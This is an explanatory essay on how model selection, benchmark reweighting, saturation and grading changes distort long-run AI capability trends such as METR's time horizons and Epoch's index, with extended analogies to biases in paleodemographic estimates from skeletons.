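# Selection and composition effects in long-run AI capability trends

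## What an AI capability trend is made of

An AI capability trend is a series of measurements of what AI systems can do, ordered by date and read as one curve. Researchers use these curves to estimate how fast AI is improving and to forecast when systems will be able to do work that takes a person weeks. A curve that covers six or seven years usually combines systems of very different ability, tests that different people wrote in different years, and scoring rules that changed. Some of the slope can come from those changes.

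Anyone who plots an AI capability trend must choose which systems to measure, which tasks to give them, how to score the attempts, and which date to attach to each result. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, documented its choices in detail in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It picked 12 models released between 2019 and 2025 that were at the frontier, meaning the best measured performance of any included system up to a given date. The 170 tasks, most of them in software, take a person between one second and 30 hours. The team wrote 66 of the shortest tasks itself so that the suite could measure models from before 2023. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and where a task produces a graded score, the team set the cut-off at human performance. Each model is plotted at the date its developer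 first announced it. OpenAI no longer offers the original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the team ran the nearest available substitutes and plotted them at the original dates.

The people who build a capability trend choose which models and results to include, and they could choose differently. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, drops every model released before 2023 because it lacks data on them, along with any model that has fewer than four benchmark scores. If a model was run at several settings, Epoch keeps the best result on each benchmark. METR does not promise complete coverage either. Its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it has not measured. A flat stretch in METR's curve may therefore mean only that METR lacked the capacity to test the model that would have raised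 it.

### Scores, indexes and time horizons

The simplest series plots scores on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a system gets right on the first attempt. Such a chart is easy to read, but the scale has a floor and a ceiling, and near either end large differences in ability produce almost no difference in score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, places many benchmarks on one scale because each benchmark alone covers too narrow a range of ability to show a long trend.

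A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each given a quarter of the weight. The company often revises the tests, weights and graders, and released nine versions between January and November 2026. After the August revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved all its published results to the new version. A chart is therefore consistent if all its scores come from one version, but not if it combines scores published under different versions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

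The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical model, rather than hand-set weights, to estimate one capability value per system from scores on 59 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched. If that relationship holds, a straight line on the ECI chart and an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons in working hours describe the same progress, so a reader has to check the vertical axes before comparing the shapes of the two charts.

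The time horizon measures ability in human working time. It is the length of task, timed on people, that an AI system is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs each model on each task several times, and fits one curve per model:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

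Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, and the fit supplies $h$ and $\beta$ for each model. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use when rearranged into odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

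METR estimates GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 137 minutes. If $\beta = 1$, the odds of success are 4 to 1, or 80%, on a task that takes a person 34 minutes, a quarter of the horizon. On a task of a little over nine hours, four times the horizon, the odds are 1 to 4, or 20%. With a smaller $\beta$, these two task lengths would be further apart. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.77 and 1.

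People often misread this number as the time an AI system spends working. On tasks that they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a system has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a horizon measured on them may not carry over to other work.

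Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of $h$ on release date to turn horizons into a trend. From the slope, they estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026), but it later marked measurements above 16 hours on the enlarged suite as unreliable.

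### Four distortions

Survivorship bias is the distortion that comes from observing only cases that lasted or succeeded. In the original METR study, 286 of 558 timed human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. METR rated the length of a task from the successful attempts alone, which leaves out the time spent on failed ones.

A composition effect is a change in an average that comes from changing which items are averaged, while the items themselves stay the same. For example, when Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in October 2026, the top model's lead over the best open-weights model grew from 3 points to 12. An open-weights model here is one whose developer has released the trained parameters or plans to.

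A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer distinguish between them. The second version of the CritPt benchmark has 70 physics questions. Seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis left those 30 out of its index.

A measure can keep its name while its definition changes, so that the same answer gets a different score or the score is counted on a different scale. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for grading SciCode, a coding benchmark, from 60 to 300 seconds, and correct programs that had failed for being too slow now passed.

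These distortions often occur together. When a benchmark saturates and the curator replaces it with a harder one, the replacement produces a composition effect. If the new test also has a stricter grader, the definition changes too. The October revision of the Intelligence Index had several of these features at once, so the headline numbers cannot isolate a single cause for the growth of the open-weights gap.

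### Splitting a change in an index

For composition effects, simple arithmetic does isolate the cause, provided the curator publishes results for each group of tasks. Write the index at time $t$ (a date here, not a task length) as a weighted sum of success rates $s$ over task groups $g$, with weights $w$ that add up to one:

$$I_t = \sum_g w_{g,t}\, s_{g,t}$$

The change between date 0 and date 1 then splits exactly into two parts:

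$$I_1 - I_0 = \underbrace{\sum_g w_{g,0}\,(s_{g,1}-s_{g,0})}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g (w_{g,1}-w_{g,0})\,s_{g,1}}_{\text{change of weights}}$$

The within-group part is the change the index would have shown if its weights had stayed the same. The rest of the change is the composition effect. Suppose an index has two groups, easy tasks and hard tasks. Systems improve by 10 points on both, while the curator shifts most of the weight to the hard tasks to leave more room for scores to rise.

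| | Success rate, date 0 | Success rate, date 1 | Weight, date 0 | Weight, date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 80% | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Hard tasks | 10% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Index | 73 | 48 | | |

At date 0 the index is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73. At date 1 it is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 = 48. The index fell by 25 points although the systems improved by 10 points in both groups. With the old weights, it would have risen to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83. Improvement within the groups therefore contributes +10 points, and the change in weights contributes −35.

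With two groups, the composition effect equals the weight that moved to the hard tasks times the difference between the hard and easy success rates. Here that is 0.5 × (20 − 90) = −35. The effect is large because the two success rates are far apart, and it would be close to zero if systems did about equally well on both groups. Composition can also raise the index. If the easy tasks' weight rises from 40% to 90% while the success rates stay at 80% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, the index climbs from 38 to 73 without any system having improved.

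Something close to the first case happened in January 2026. Artificial Analysis removed three tests from its index, including MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and added three new ones. VentureBeat reported that top models scored 50 or below on the new version, compared with 73 on the old one. The models had not changed, so the within-group part was zero and the revision caused the whole drop of at least 23 points. Plotting the two versions as one line would have wrongly shown a sharp fall in capability.

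The split between within-group gain and composition effect depends on the choice of weights when the groups gain different amounts. The choice made no difference in the worked example because both groups gained the same 10 points. If the hard tasks instead rise from 10% to 40%, the within-group gain is 12 points at the old weights and 22 at the new ones. The index falls from 73 to 60 either way, so the composition effect is −25 points at the old weights and −35 at the new ones. Both results are valid, but they measure progress on different mixes of tasks, so an analyst should state which weights a chart uses or give both results.

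The formula also requires a success rate for every group on both dates. A new test has no success rates for earlier systems unless somebody runs them on it. If those systems are no longer available, the split can't be calculated without further assumptions about how they would have done.

### Which way the slope moves

Artifacts can understate progress as well as inflate it, so their presence alone is not a reason to discount a steep trend. In the two-group index, reweighting can hide real progress or create the appearance of progress, depending on its direction. Saturation tends to flatten a curve of scores, because systems near the ceiling can keep improving while their scores barely rise. For time horizons, the direction of the bias depends on whether an error affects early or late systems more. Because the chart is logarithmic, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor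 shifts the whole line up or down without changing the doubling time.

An error in METR's curve fitting steepened its measured trend. Until March 2026, the fitting included a penalty term that made every fitted curve too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Correcting the error cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, and its effect on the trend depends on how many doublings the window covers. It has little effect over the nearly twelve doublings from GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds to the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3. In a window with only three doublings, the same error at the last point is about a tenth of the measured growth.

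A larger case of steepening comes from timing the tasks differently. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real open-source software projects, using annotators' estimates of how long each fix should take instead of timed human attempts. The horizon doubled in around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. They found that the annotators had underestimated the time needed for the easiest tasks in particular. These underestimates lower the measured horizons of weaker, mostly earlier models, which shortens the doubling time. That probably accounts for some of the gap, though the two task suites also differ in other ways.

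Other errors barely change the slope. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, all the models' horizons will be too long together, so Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single model's horizon. Leaving out failed human attempts also seems to shift the horizons as a group. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with failed attempts counted and found horizons 28 to 47% longer, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Survivorship in the human timings is therefore a serious problem for judging whether a given model can do a day's work, but has little effect on the estimated growth rate.

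That reanalysis could not test for one bias that might change the slope of the trend. If METR's stronger human testers tended to get the harder tasks, the rated times for those tasks are shorter than they would have been with the testers who did the easy ones. The newest models, whose horizons depend most on the hard tasks, would then look less capable than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

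## What skeletons teach about averages from selected samples

Paleodemography is the study of past populations through their remains, mainly skeletons. Paleodemographers have worked for half a century on the problem that whether a case gets observed depends partly on what the observer wants to measure. The same problem affects METR's timings of successful human attempts. The arguments in paleodemography are older and better developed than anything in AI measurement, and most of the arithmetic is simple.

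### From bones to ages at death

Osteologists, who study bones, estimate a child's age at death from the development of the teeth and the length of the long bones. Children mature at similar rates, so the estimate is usually good to within a few years. Skeletal development ends in the twenties. After that, the signs of age are mostly wear and deterioration, which proceed at different speeds in different people. The standard methods for adults are to examine the surfaces of two pelvic joints, the pubic symphysis at the front and the sacroiliac joint at the back, and sort them into stages from young to old. To turn a stage into an age, osteologists look up the ages of people at that stage in a reference collection, a set of skeletons with recorded ages at death.

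These methods do badly with older adults. *Paleodemography*, a review of the field by Boldsen, Milner and Ousley (2021), describes a test in which Milner examined 234 modern American skeletons without seeing their recorded ages. Both pelvic methods underestimated most of the ages. A newer method that scans the pubic symphysis in three dimensions never gave anyone over 50 an age above 52, and its estimates for that group were 27 years too low on average. With such a ceiling, a cemetery of seventy-year-olds would appear to hold middle-aged people. Boldsen and colleagues conclude that published studies of archaeological skeletons are wrong to show so few people over 50, though some osteologists, including Richard Meindl, defend the conventional methods.

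The skeletons are also selected several times before anyone estimates their ages. Infants' small bones decay faster than adults'. Building work exposes more cemeteries near cities than in the countryside. The sample also depends on where archaeologists dig within a cemetery. At Tirup in Denmark, many babies lay around the choir of the church, women often lay north of it and men south, and most people with signs of leprosy lay to the west. A trench on one side would have badly skewed the picture of the parish, and archaeologists avoided this only by excavating the whole churchyard.

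Even a complete and perfectly preserved cemetery contains only the dead. The risk of dying at 30 is the number of people who died at 30 divided by the number who were alive at 30, and a cemetery supplies only the first number. Researchers commonly estimate the second by counting everyone who died at 30 or later. That works if the population was stationary, meaning that births and deaths balanced at constant rates and nobody moved in or out. Otherwise, the count mixes birth cohorts of different sizes, and the calculated risks are wrong even if every skeleton's age is estimated correctly.

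### Life expectancy at birth and after infancy

Suppose that of every 100 babies, 40 die at age 1 and the other 60 die at age 60. Life expectancy at birth is the mean of all 100 ages at death:

$$\frac{40 \times 1 + 60 \times 60}{100} = 36.4$$

Nobody in this population dies at or near 36. The mean age at death of those who outlive infancy is 60. This is a conditional average, meaning that it covers only the cases that meet a condition. If better infant care cuts the early deaths from 40 to 20, life expectancy at birth rises to 48.2, although adults live no longer than before. The whole gain of 11.8 years is a composition effect.

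Real populations without modern medicine show the same gap between the two averages. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, assembled records of deaths from small societies that anthropologists had studied directly. In the five hunter-gatherer groups with the least outside contact, life expectancy at birth ranged from 21 to 37 years. On average, 57% of children reached 15, and 64% of those reached 45. People who were 45 could expect to live about 21 more years, so a group with a life expectancy in the thirties could still have a fair number of grandparents. Across the societies with good data, the most common age of adult death was about 72.

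A life table lists, for each age, how many of a birth cohort are still alive and how much longer they can expect to live. In most tables built from prehistoric skeletons, only 2 to 9% of people reach 50, and those who reach 45 have 3 to 7 years left. Gurven and Kaplan compared living foragers with a composite of such tables. The skeletons implied lower death rates than the foragers had up to about age 2, but rates more than seven times higher by age 45. Known errors would bias the rates in these directions, because infant bones disappear and the methods for estimating age at death make old people look middle-aged. Gurven and Kaplan argued that prehistoric people differed too little genetically from living foragers to have aged so much faster, so the samples or the methods must be at fault.

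They then estimated how much the correction might matter. Demographers often describe adult mortality with a death rate that starts at some level $a$ and grows exponentially with age $x$:

$$h(x) = a\,e^{bx}$$

Among the living groups, those with higher starting mortality had a slower rise in mortality with age. In the skeletal composite, mortality rose too fast for its starting level. When Gurven and Kaplan kept the composite's starting level $a$ but replaced its rate of rise $b$ with the one predicted from the living groups, the share of people alive at 50 went from 4% to 24%, and remaining life expectancy at 45 went from 6 years to 19. Life expectancy at birth rose only from 20 years to 28, because it depends mostly on deaths in childhood. Looking only at life expectancy at birth would therefore have hidden most of the error.

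The correction partly assumes its conclusion, since it makes ancient people follow the modern pattern. The pattern is also weaker evidence than its correlation of 0.994 suggests, because chance errors alone tend to make the fitted values of $a$ and $b$ trade off against each other. The living groups are a selected sample too. Gurven and Kaplan mention that 33 of 105 isolated indigenous groups in Brazil died out between 1900 and 1957, and nobody could later interview those groups about their dead. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* (2007) reports that the Hiwi of Venezuela had high rates of violence and adult death, which may represent the Paleolithic better than the lower, disease-driven rates in the most cited forager studies. Using the Hiwi, the harshest of the well-documented groups, as the comparison reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because a Hiwi aged 45 could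 still expect about 18 more years, three times the figure from the skeletal composite.

### How births change the mean age at death

In the example population, a cemetery gives the right life expectancy only if the number of births stays the same from year to year. The people who die at 60 this year come from the births of 60 years ago. If births have been growing, that cohort was small, while the babies who die this year come from a large recent one. Let $d_a$ be the share of each cohort that dies at age $a$, and let births grow at a continuous rate $r$. The mean age at death in any year is then

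$$\bar{a} = \frac{\sum_a a\,d_a\,e^{-ra}}{\sum_a d_a\,e^{-ra}}$$

If births grow by 2% a year, the number 60 years ago was $e^{-1.2}$, or about 30%, of today's. For every 39 deaths at age 1 there are then 18 at age 60, so the mean age at death falls to about 19.6, even though each baby's survival prospects are the same as before.

| Yearly growth in births | Births per 1,000 people | Share of deaths at age 1 | Mean age at death | Life expectancy at birth |
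|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | 14 | 17% | 50.0 | 36.4 |
| 0% | 27 | 40% | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| 1% | 36 | 55% | 27.8 | 36.4 |
| 2% | 47 | 68% | 19.6 | 36.4 |

In the table, the mean age at death falls as the birth rate rises, while life expectancy stays the same. *On generating birth rates from skeletal populations* (Horowitz, Armelagos and Wachter, 1988) restates Sattenspiel and Harpending's 1983 objection that the number paleodemographers calculate from skeletons and call life expectancy at birth is actually the mean age at death. In a stationary population, life expectancy and the mean age at death both equal one divided by the birth rate. In a growing population, the mean age at death stays fairly close to the inverse of the birth rate (19.6 against 21.4 years at 2% growth) but falls below life expectancy. *Pattern matching of age‐at‐death distributions in paleodemographic analysis* (Milner,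 Humpf and Harpending, 1989) found the same tendency in model distributions built from the fertility and mortality of two living societies, the !Kung and the Yanomamo. Fertility affected these distributions more than mortality did.

A cemetery alone can't show which of the two is at work. In the bottom row of the table, 68% of the dead are infants, but a stationary population that lost 68% of its babies would leave the same skeletons. Meindl, Mensforth and York (2001) argue in *Overcoming Biases in the Paleodemographic Record* that a continuum of populations with different growth rates could have filled any prehistoric cemetery with the same age proportions. Anyone who assumes zero growth for a growing population will underestimate its life expectancy, sometimes greatly.

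How much this matters depends on how fast populations grew. Growth of 1% a year can't have lasted long, since Boldsen and colleagues calculate that a single couple would have about 127 billion descendants after 2,500 years at that rate. The average over millennia must have been a tiny fraction of a percent, and at 0.1% the mean age at death in the example drops only from 36.4 to 35.6. But a cemetery serves one community or a few neighbouring ones, which could grow quickly for some generations and then shrink or vanish. Gurven and Kaplan found average growth of about 1% a year among the foraging groups for which they had fertility and child survival data. The objection is therefore strongest for cemeteries that were in use for a short time, because long use tends to average out periods of growth and decline.

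The dispute has mattered most for the spread of farming. A lower average age at death in farmers' cemeteries could mean that farming made people die younger, or that it made them have more children. Researchers now often adopt the second reading and use the proportion of young skeletons as an indicator of fertility. Boldsen and colleagues report that this indicator points to at least one fairly rapid rise in fertility during the shift to agriculture. *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios* (2023) extends the approach to small cemeteries by simulating many samples, each the same size as the one under study, from populations with plausible mortality. This gives an estimate of growth, but the method needs mortality estimates from another source.

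### The osteological paradox

In 1992 James Wood and colleagues published *The Osteological Paradox*, which criticized judging a population's health by the marks of disease on its skeletons. Besides population growth, the paper raised two problems. The first is selective mortality, meaning that people who die at a given age tend to have been frailer than those of the same age who survive. The second is that people differ in frailty in ways their skeletons may not reveal. Together, these problems can reverse what the marks imply about the population's health.

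Bone takes time to react to illness, so a lesion shows that the person lived long enough to form one. Imagine two villages in which the same disease infects 100 children each. In the poor village, 50 die within days, before their bones change, and 50 recover with lesions. In the well-fed village, 10 die and 90 recover with lesions. If everyone is eventually buried in the village cemetery, an archaeologist will find lesions on 50% of the skeletons from the poor village and 90% of those from the well-fed one. The village with more lesions was the healthier one, because more of its children survived long enough to form them. A skeleton without lesions may have belonged to someone who never fell ill or to someone who died quickly.

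Hidden differences also distort rates over time. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) starts from the observation that the highest-risk members of any ageing cohort, whether people, animals or machines, tend to leave first. If half of a cohort of 1,000 are frail, with a 20% chance of dying each year, and half are robust, with a 2% chance, 11% of the cohort die in the first year. After ten years, about 54 frail and 409 robust members remain, and the yearly death rate has dropped to about 4%. The cohort seems to grow hardier with age, although each member's risk has stayed constant.

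Work on the paradox was slow for a decade, but researchers have since begun to test its parts one at a time. Selection occurs even in catastrophes, which might be expected to kill at random. Boldsen and colleagues cite studies of a medieval London plague pit in which people with existing health problems had been more likely to die of the Black Death. To tell whether selection distorts estimates of a particular trait, researchers need data on both the dead and the survivors.

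If frail children teethe late, osteologists who estimate age from teeth will underestimate the ages of children who died. Holman and Dolinski (2026), in *Assessing Biological Mortality Bias From Deciduous Tooth Emergence*, tested for this bias by comparing children who died with those who survived in three long-running studies from Bangladesh, Guatemala and Java. The studies had recorded when each milk tooth came through, and 125 of the 2,142 children died while they were running. In Bangladesh, the teeth of the children who died tended to come through later, but the difference was not statistically significant there or in Java. In Guatemala, the back teeth of the children who died came through early, the opposite of the expected delay. The pooled analyses found no bias.

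This result is somewhat reassuring about milk teeth, but so few children died that the Bangladeshi data could not reliably detect delays shorter than about four to ten months, depending on the tooth. Smaller delays would still matter when estimating an infant's age. The study's design is more useful than its null result because it turns a general suspicion about selected samples into a measurable difference.

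### Estimates that copy the reference collection

The objection that most unsettled the field came in 1982, ten years before the paradox, when Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel and Claude Masset published "Farewell to Paleodemography". *Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel's contributions to paleodemography* describes it as his most cited article and as a call for a new paradigm more than a literal goodbye. Bocquet-Appel and Masset argued that the ages osteologists assign to ancient skeletons partly reproduce the ages in the reference collection, an effect later named age mimicry.

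Bayes's theorem shows where the copying comes from. When an osteologist looks up the typical age of a stage in the reference collection, the answer already contains that collection's own age distribution, $P_{\text{ref}}$:

$$P(\text{age} \mid \text{stage}) = \frac{P(\text{stage} \mid \text{age})\;P_{\text{ref}}(\text{age})}{\sum_{\text{ages}} P(\text{stage} \mid \text{age})\;P_{\text{ref}}(\text{age})}$$

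Suppose a joint looks worn in 30% of young adults and 70% of old ones. The reference collection is 80% young and 20% old, while the ancient cemetery is 40% young and 60% old. In the reference collection, 37% of people with worn joints and 10% of those with unworn joints are old. In the cemetery, 54% of the joints are worn, so applying the reference percentages gives an estimate of 0.54 × 37% + 0.46 × 10%, or about 24% old. That is much closer to the reference collection's 20% than to the cemetery's true 60%, and digging up more skeletons would not change the estimate.

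Konigsberg and Frankenberg pointed out the extreme case in 1992. If a feature has no connection with age at all, the method returns the reference collection's age distribution exactly, whatever the cemetery holds. Their work also belongs to the reply, which is to use the probabilities in the other direction. Getting older wears out joints, but worn joints do not make anyone older. The chance of a worn joint at a given age can therefore carry over from one population to another, while the chance of an age given a worn joint can't. Let $q$ be the unknown share of old people in the cemetery. The 54% of worn joints must satisfy

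$$0.54 = 0.7\,q + 0.3\,(1-q)$$

which gives $q = 0.6$, the right answer. The methods that Robert Hoppa and James Vaupel collected in 2002, after a series of workshops in Rostock, generalise this step. They estimate the age distribution of the whole cemetery first, and only then use it to age the individual skeletons.

The repair makes the estimate less precise. With 50 skeletons, chance variation in the number of worn joints gives a 95% interval for $q$ of about 25% to 95%. With 675 skeletons, the interval narrows to 51% to 69%. *Osteological age-at-death estimation in an archaeological sample avoiding age-mimicry* uses a sample of 675 adults, breaks the general method into six steps and applies it with 15 scoring systems. The repair also assumes that joints wore out at the same ages in the past as they do now. If hard labour had worn the joints of 40% of the cemetery's young adults instead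 of 30%, the same equation would give 70% as the share who were old.

Researchers now disagree more about how well the remedies work than about the diagnosis. The most widely used remedy is transition analysis, which estimates the chance that a person of each age has passed from one stage to the next. *Applicability, reliability, and accuracy of age‐at‐death estimation methods* (2025), a study of a contemporary Italian population, calls it effective against mimicry. Boldsen, who led its development, and his co-authors are more critical, saying that it beats the conventional methods but that its age ranges are often too wide to be much use for a single skeleton. Beyond about 50, the bones carry so little information that the estimate depends mostly on the assumed age distribution. When that distribution comes from 17th-century Danish burial records, estimates for older skeletons drift towards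 75, the most common age of adult death in those records, so they copy the burial records instead of the reference collection.

Better indicators would help more than better statistics. Boldsen and colleagues report early results from 20 traits across the whole skeleton. In 537 people from around the world, estimated and recorded ages had a correlation of 0.91, just over the 0.9 that Bocquet-Appel and Masset had asked for, with a typical error of about eight years. The method still underestimates the ages of the oldest people, and some mimicry remains. Four decades after "Farewell to Paleodemography", researchers understand these biases well but can only partly remove them.

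### Carrying the questions over to AI

For any trend series, a reader can ask what could enter the sample, what the average is conditional on, and whether the rate of entry changed. METR's original series included only frontier models, so its slope measures how fast the best available system improved. Typical systems may have improved faster or slower.

People tend to drop the conditions when they repeat a number. "Hunter-gatherers lived to about 30" leaves out "on average, from birth" and so loses most of its meaning. Many AI results have equally important conditions. METR, for example, rates task lengths using only successful human attempts. An average over things that ended in the same year also depends on how quickly new ones were being added. If researchers publish more new benchmarks every year, the average age of benchmarks that saturate this year will fall even if each benchmark lasts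 as long as before, for the same reason that the mean age at death fell to 19.6.

The comparison with skeletons has limits, several of which make AI trends easier to study. Developers announce their models on known dates, so nothing like age mimicry can distort the horizontal axis. A similar distortion can affect the vertical axis, because a statistical model with little data about a system relies on its built-in assumptions. The penalty term that made METR's fitted curves too shallow was an assumption of this kind. Curators can also write down their rules for including models and tasks, whereas nobody recorded why some graves survived and others did not.

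Evaluators' largest advantage over archaeologists is that they can rerun many old tests. They can give a 2023 benchmark to a 2026 model, or a new benchmark to an old model whose parameters are still available, whereas an archaeologist can't find out how long someone who died at 5 would otherwise have lived. Retesting fills in the missing cases directly, much as Holman and Dolinski did by finding records of children who survived. It isn't possible when the developer has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

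Paleodemographers can judge whether a life table is plausible because people in very different societies age in broadly similar ways. This let Gurven and Kaplan conclude that something was wrong with a life table in which hardly anyone passed 50. AI systems have no known natural rate of improvement, so researchers can't dismiss a doubling time of 70 days, or one of two years, because it looks implausible. They have to check it by measuring again with the missing systems and tasks included.

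## Choosing which AI systems enter the series

Someone building a trend series can plot every release, only those that set a record, each developer's main numbered models, or the models of one developer. These rules can give very different slopes. Suppose developers release two large models in one year, scoring 100 and 104. The next year they release two more, scoring 110 and 114, along with three small models scoring 96, 98 and 100. The average score of each year's releases rises from 102 to 103.6, while the best score rises from 104 to 114. Without the small models, the average would have risen to 112, the same 10-point gain as the best score.

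Counting only main numbered releases excludes the small models, but it makes the sample depend on how developers name their models. One company may give a modest update a new number while another saves new numbers for large improvements, and either may change its practice partway through the series. Following a single developer makes the models easier to compare, but the slope may not represent the rest of the field.

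Most long-run charts include only models that set a record. This rule discards almost half of METR's data, since 17 of the 33 models it had measured on its original suite by January 2026 set a record. The trend also depends on which kinds of system are included. Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The frontier for models without this ability had advanced by 6 points a year.

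### Why more entries raise the maximum

A frontier is a running maximum. If system $i$ has score $x_i$ and release date $d_i$, the frontier at time $t$ is

$$M(t) = \max_{i:\,d_i \le t} x_i$$

A new entry can raise this number or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. Now suppose that progress stops, and developers keep releasing systems whose scores scatter by chance around the same average. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one score is at most $x$, the probability that all $n$ scores are at most $x$ is $F(x)^n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. For scores that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum is

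$$E[M_n] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma$$

where $c_n$ depends only on the number of entries.

| Entries, $n$ | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean ($c_n$) | Expected number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The last column follows because each of the first $n$ systems is equally likely to be the best so far, so the $n$th has a 1-in-$n$ chance of setting a record. Fifty equally good systems would set between four and five records on average, and a chart of only those records would slope upwards.

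If the scatter comes from real differences between systems, the best one is as good as its score, and users have access to something better than before, even though nobody has become better at building AI. If the scatter is measurement error, the top-scoring system is probably worse than its score, and there may not be any system as good as the frontier on the chart.

For a broad index, the second problem seems fairly small. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 imply standard errors of roughly 0.9 to 1.5 index points. Going from 5 entries to 50 raises $c_n$ by 1.09, which would add between 1 and 1.6 points to the frontier. If that happened over two years, it would account for about 5% of a 28-point rise. Because $c_n$ grows more and more slowly as entries accumulate, a growing number of releases can distort a short series but can't sustain a linear rise over a long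 one.

Release frequency also has an effect that doesn't involve chance. Between releases, the public frontier doesn't move while the developer's methods continue to improve. The chart is on average three months behind with a release every six months, and one month behind with a release every two months. A developer that switches from the first schedule to the second gains two months of progress on the chart, or about 2.3 points at 14 points a year, even if its methods improve no faster. The gain happens only once, but in a series of a year or two it can look like an acceleration.

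### The best of several settings or variants

Picking the best of several results for one model has the same effect as adding models. Because Epoch's index keeps the best result on each benchmark, a model's row may combine results from different settings. Part of the gain is real, because more computing time often produces better answers. The part that comes from chance grows with the number of settings tried. If older models have one setting and newer ones have five, the newer scores are too high by up to 1.16 standard errors on each benchmark, which makes the slope a little too steep.

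An evaluator can avoid this by using one set of tasks to choose and another to score, since luck on the first set should not carry over to the second. METR picks the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, on a small development set, then makes six runs per task on a separate, larger test set.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had no such separation in early 2025. Its users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's skill from the systems it beat and their strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) searched about 5,800 of these contests, collected between January and March 2025, for unannounced models and found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta's were on the site just before it released Llama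 4, and it had 16 more on the image leaderboard. Developers with this kind of access could test many variants, publish the rating of the best one and withdraw the rest.

The team then tried the method with models from Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard. It submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names. These scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. It also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

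The difference between the identical copies is well within the margins of error of about 21 points on each score, as expected. If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. Publishing the better of two identical copies would then gain 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would gain about 22. A developer with 27 real variants would gain at least that much, because the variants differ and the developer also benefits from choosing the one voters like best. The paper's simulations are less useful because its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants while its text gives about 50 points from 20, and these can't both be right for the same spread of scores.

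More variants also give a developer more prompts to train on. In the team's own test, going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts it collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. Training on those prompts can raise a model's true score on the leaderboard, but may not improve its other abilities.

Publishing only the best of several privately tested variants distorts a trend series if the practice grew over time. If every developer had always published the best of 27 variants, all ratings would be too high by a similar amount and the slope would be unaffected. But some developers did more private testing than others, and nobody outside Chatbot Arena knows how this changed over time. Its ratings from this period are therefore poor evidence for small differences in the rate of progress.

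### Old systems that drop out

When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold before they could use the scaffold's tools. METR skipped others because they had been far from the frontier when they came out and were unlikely to change the trend.

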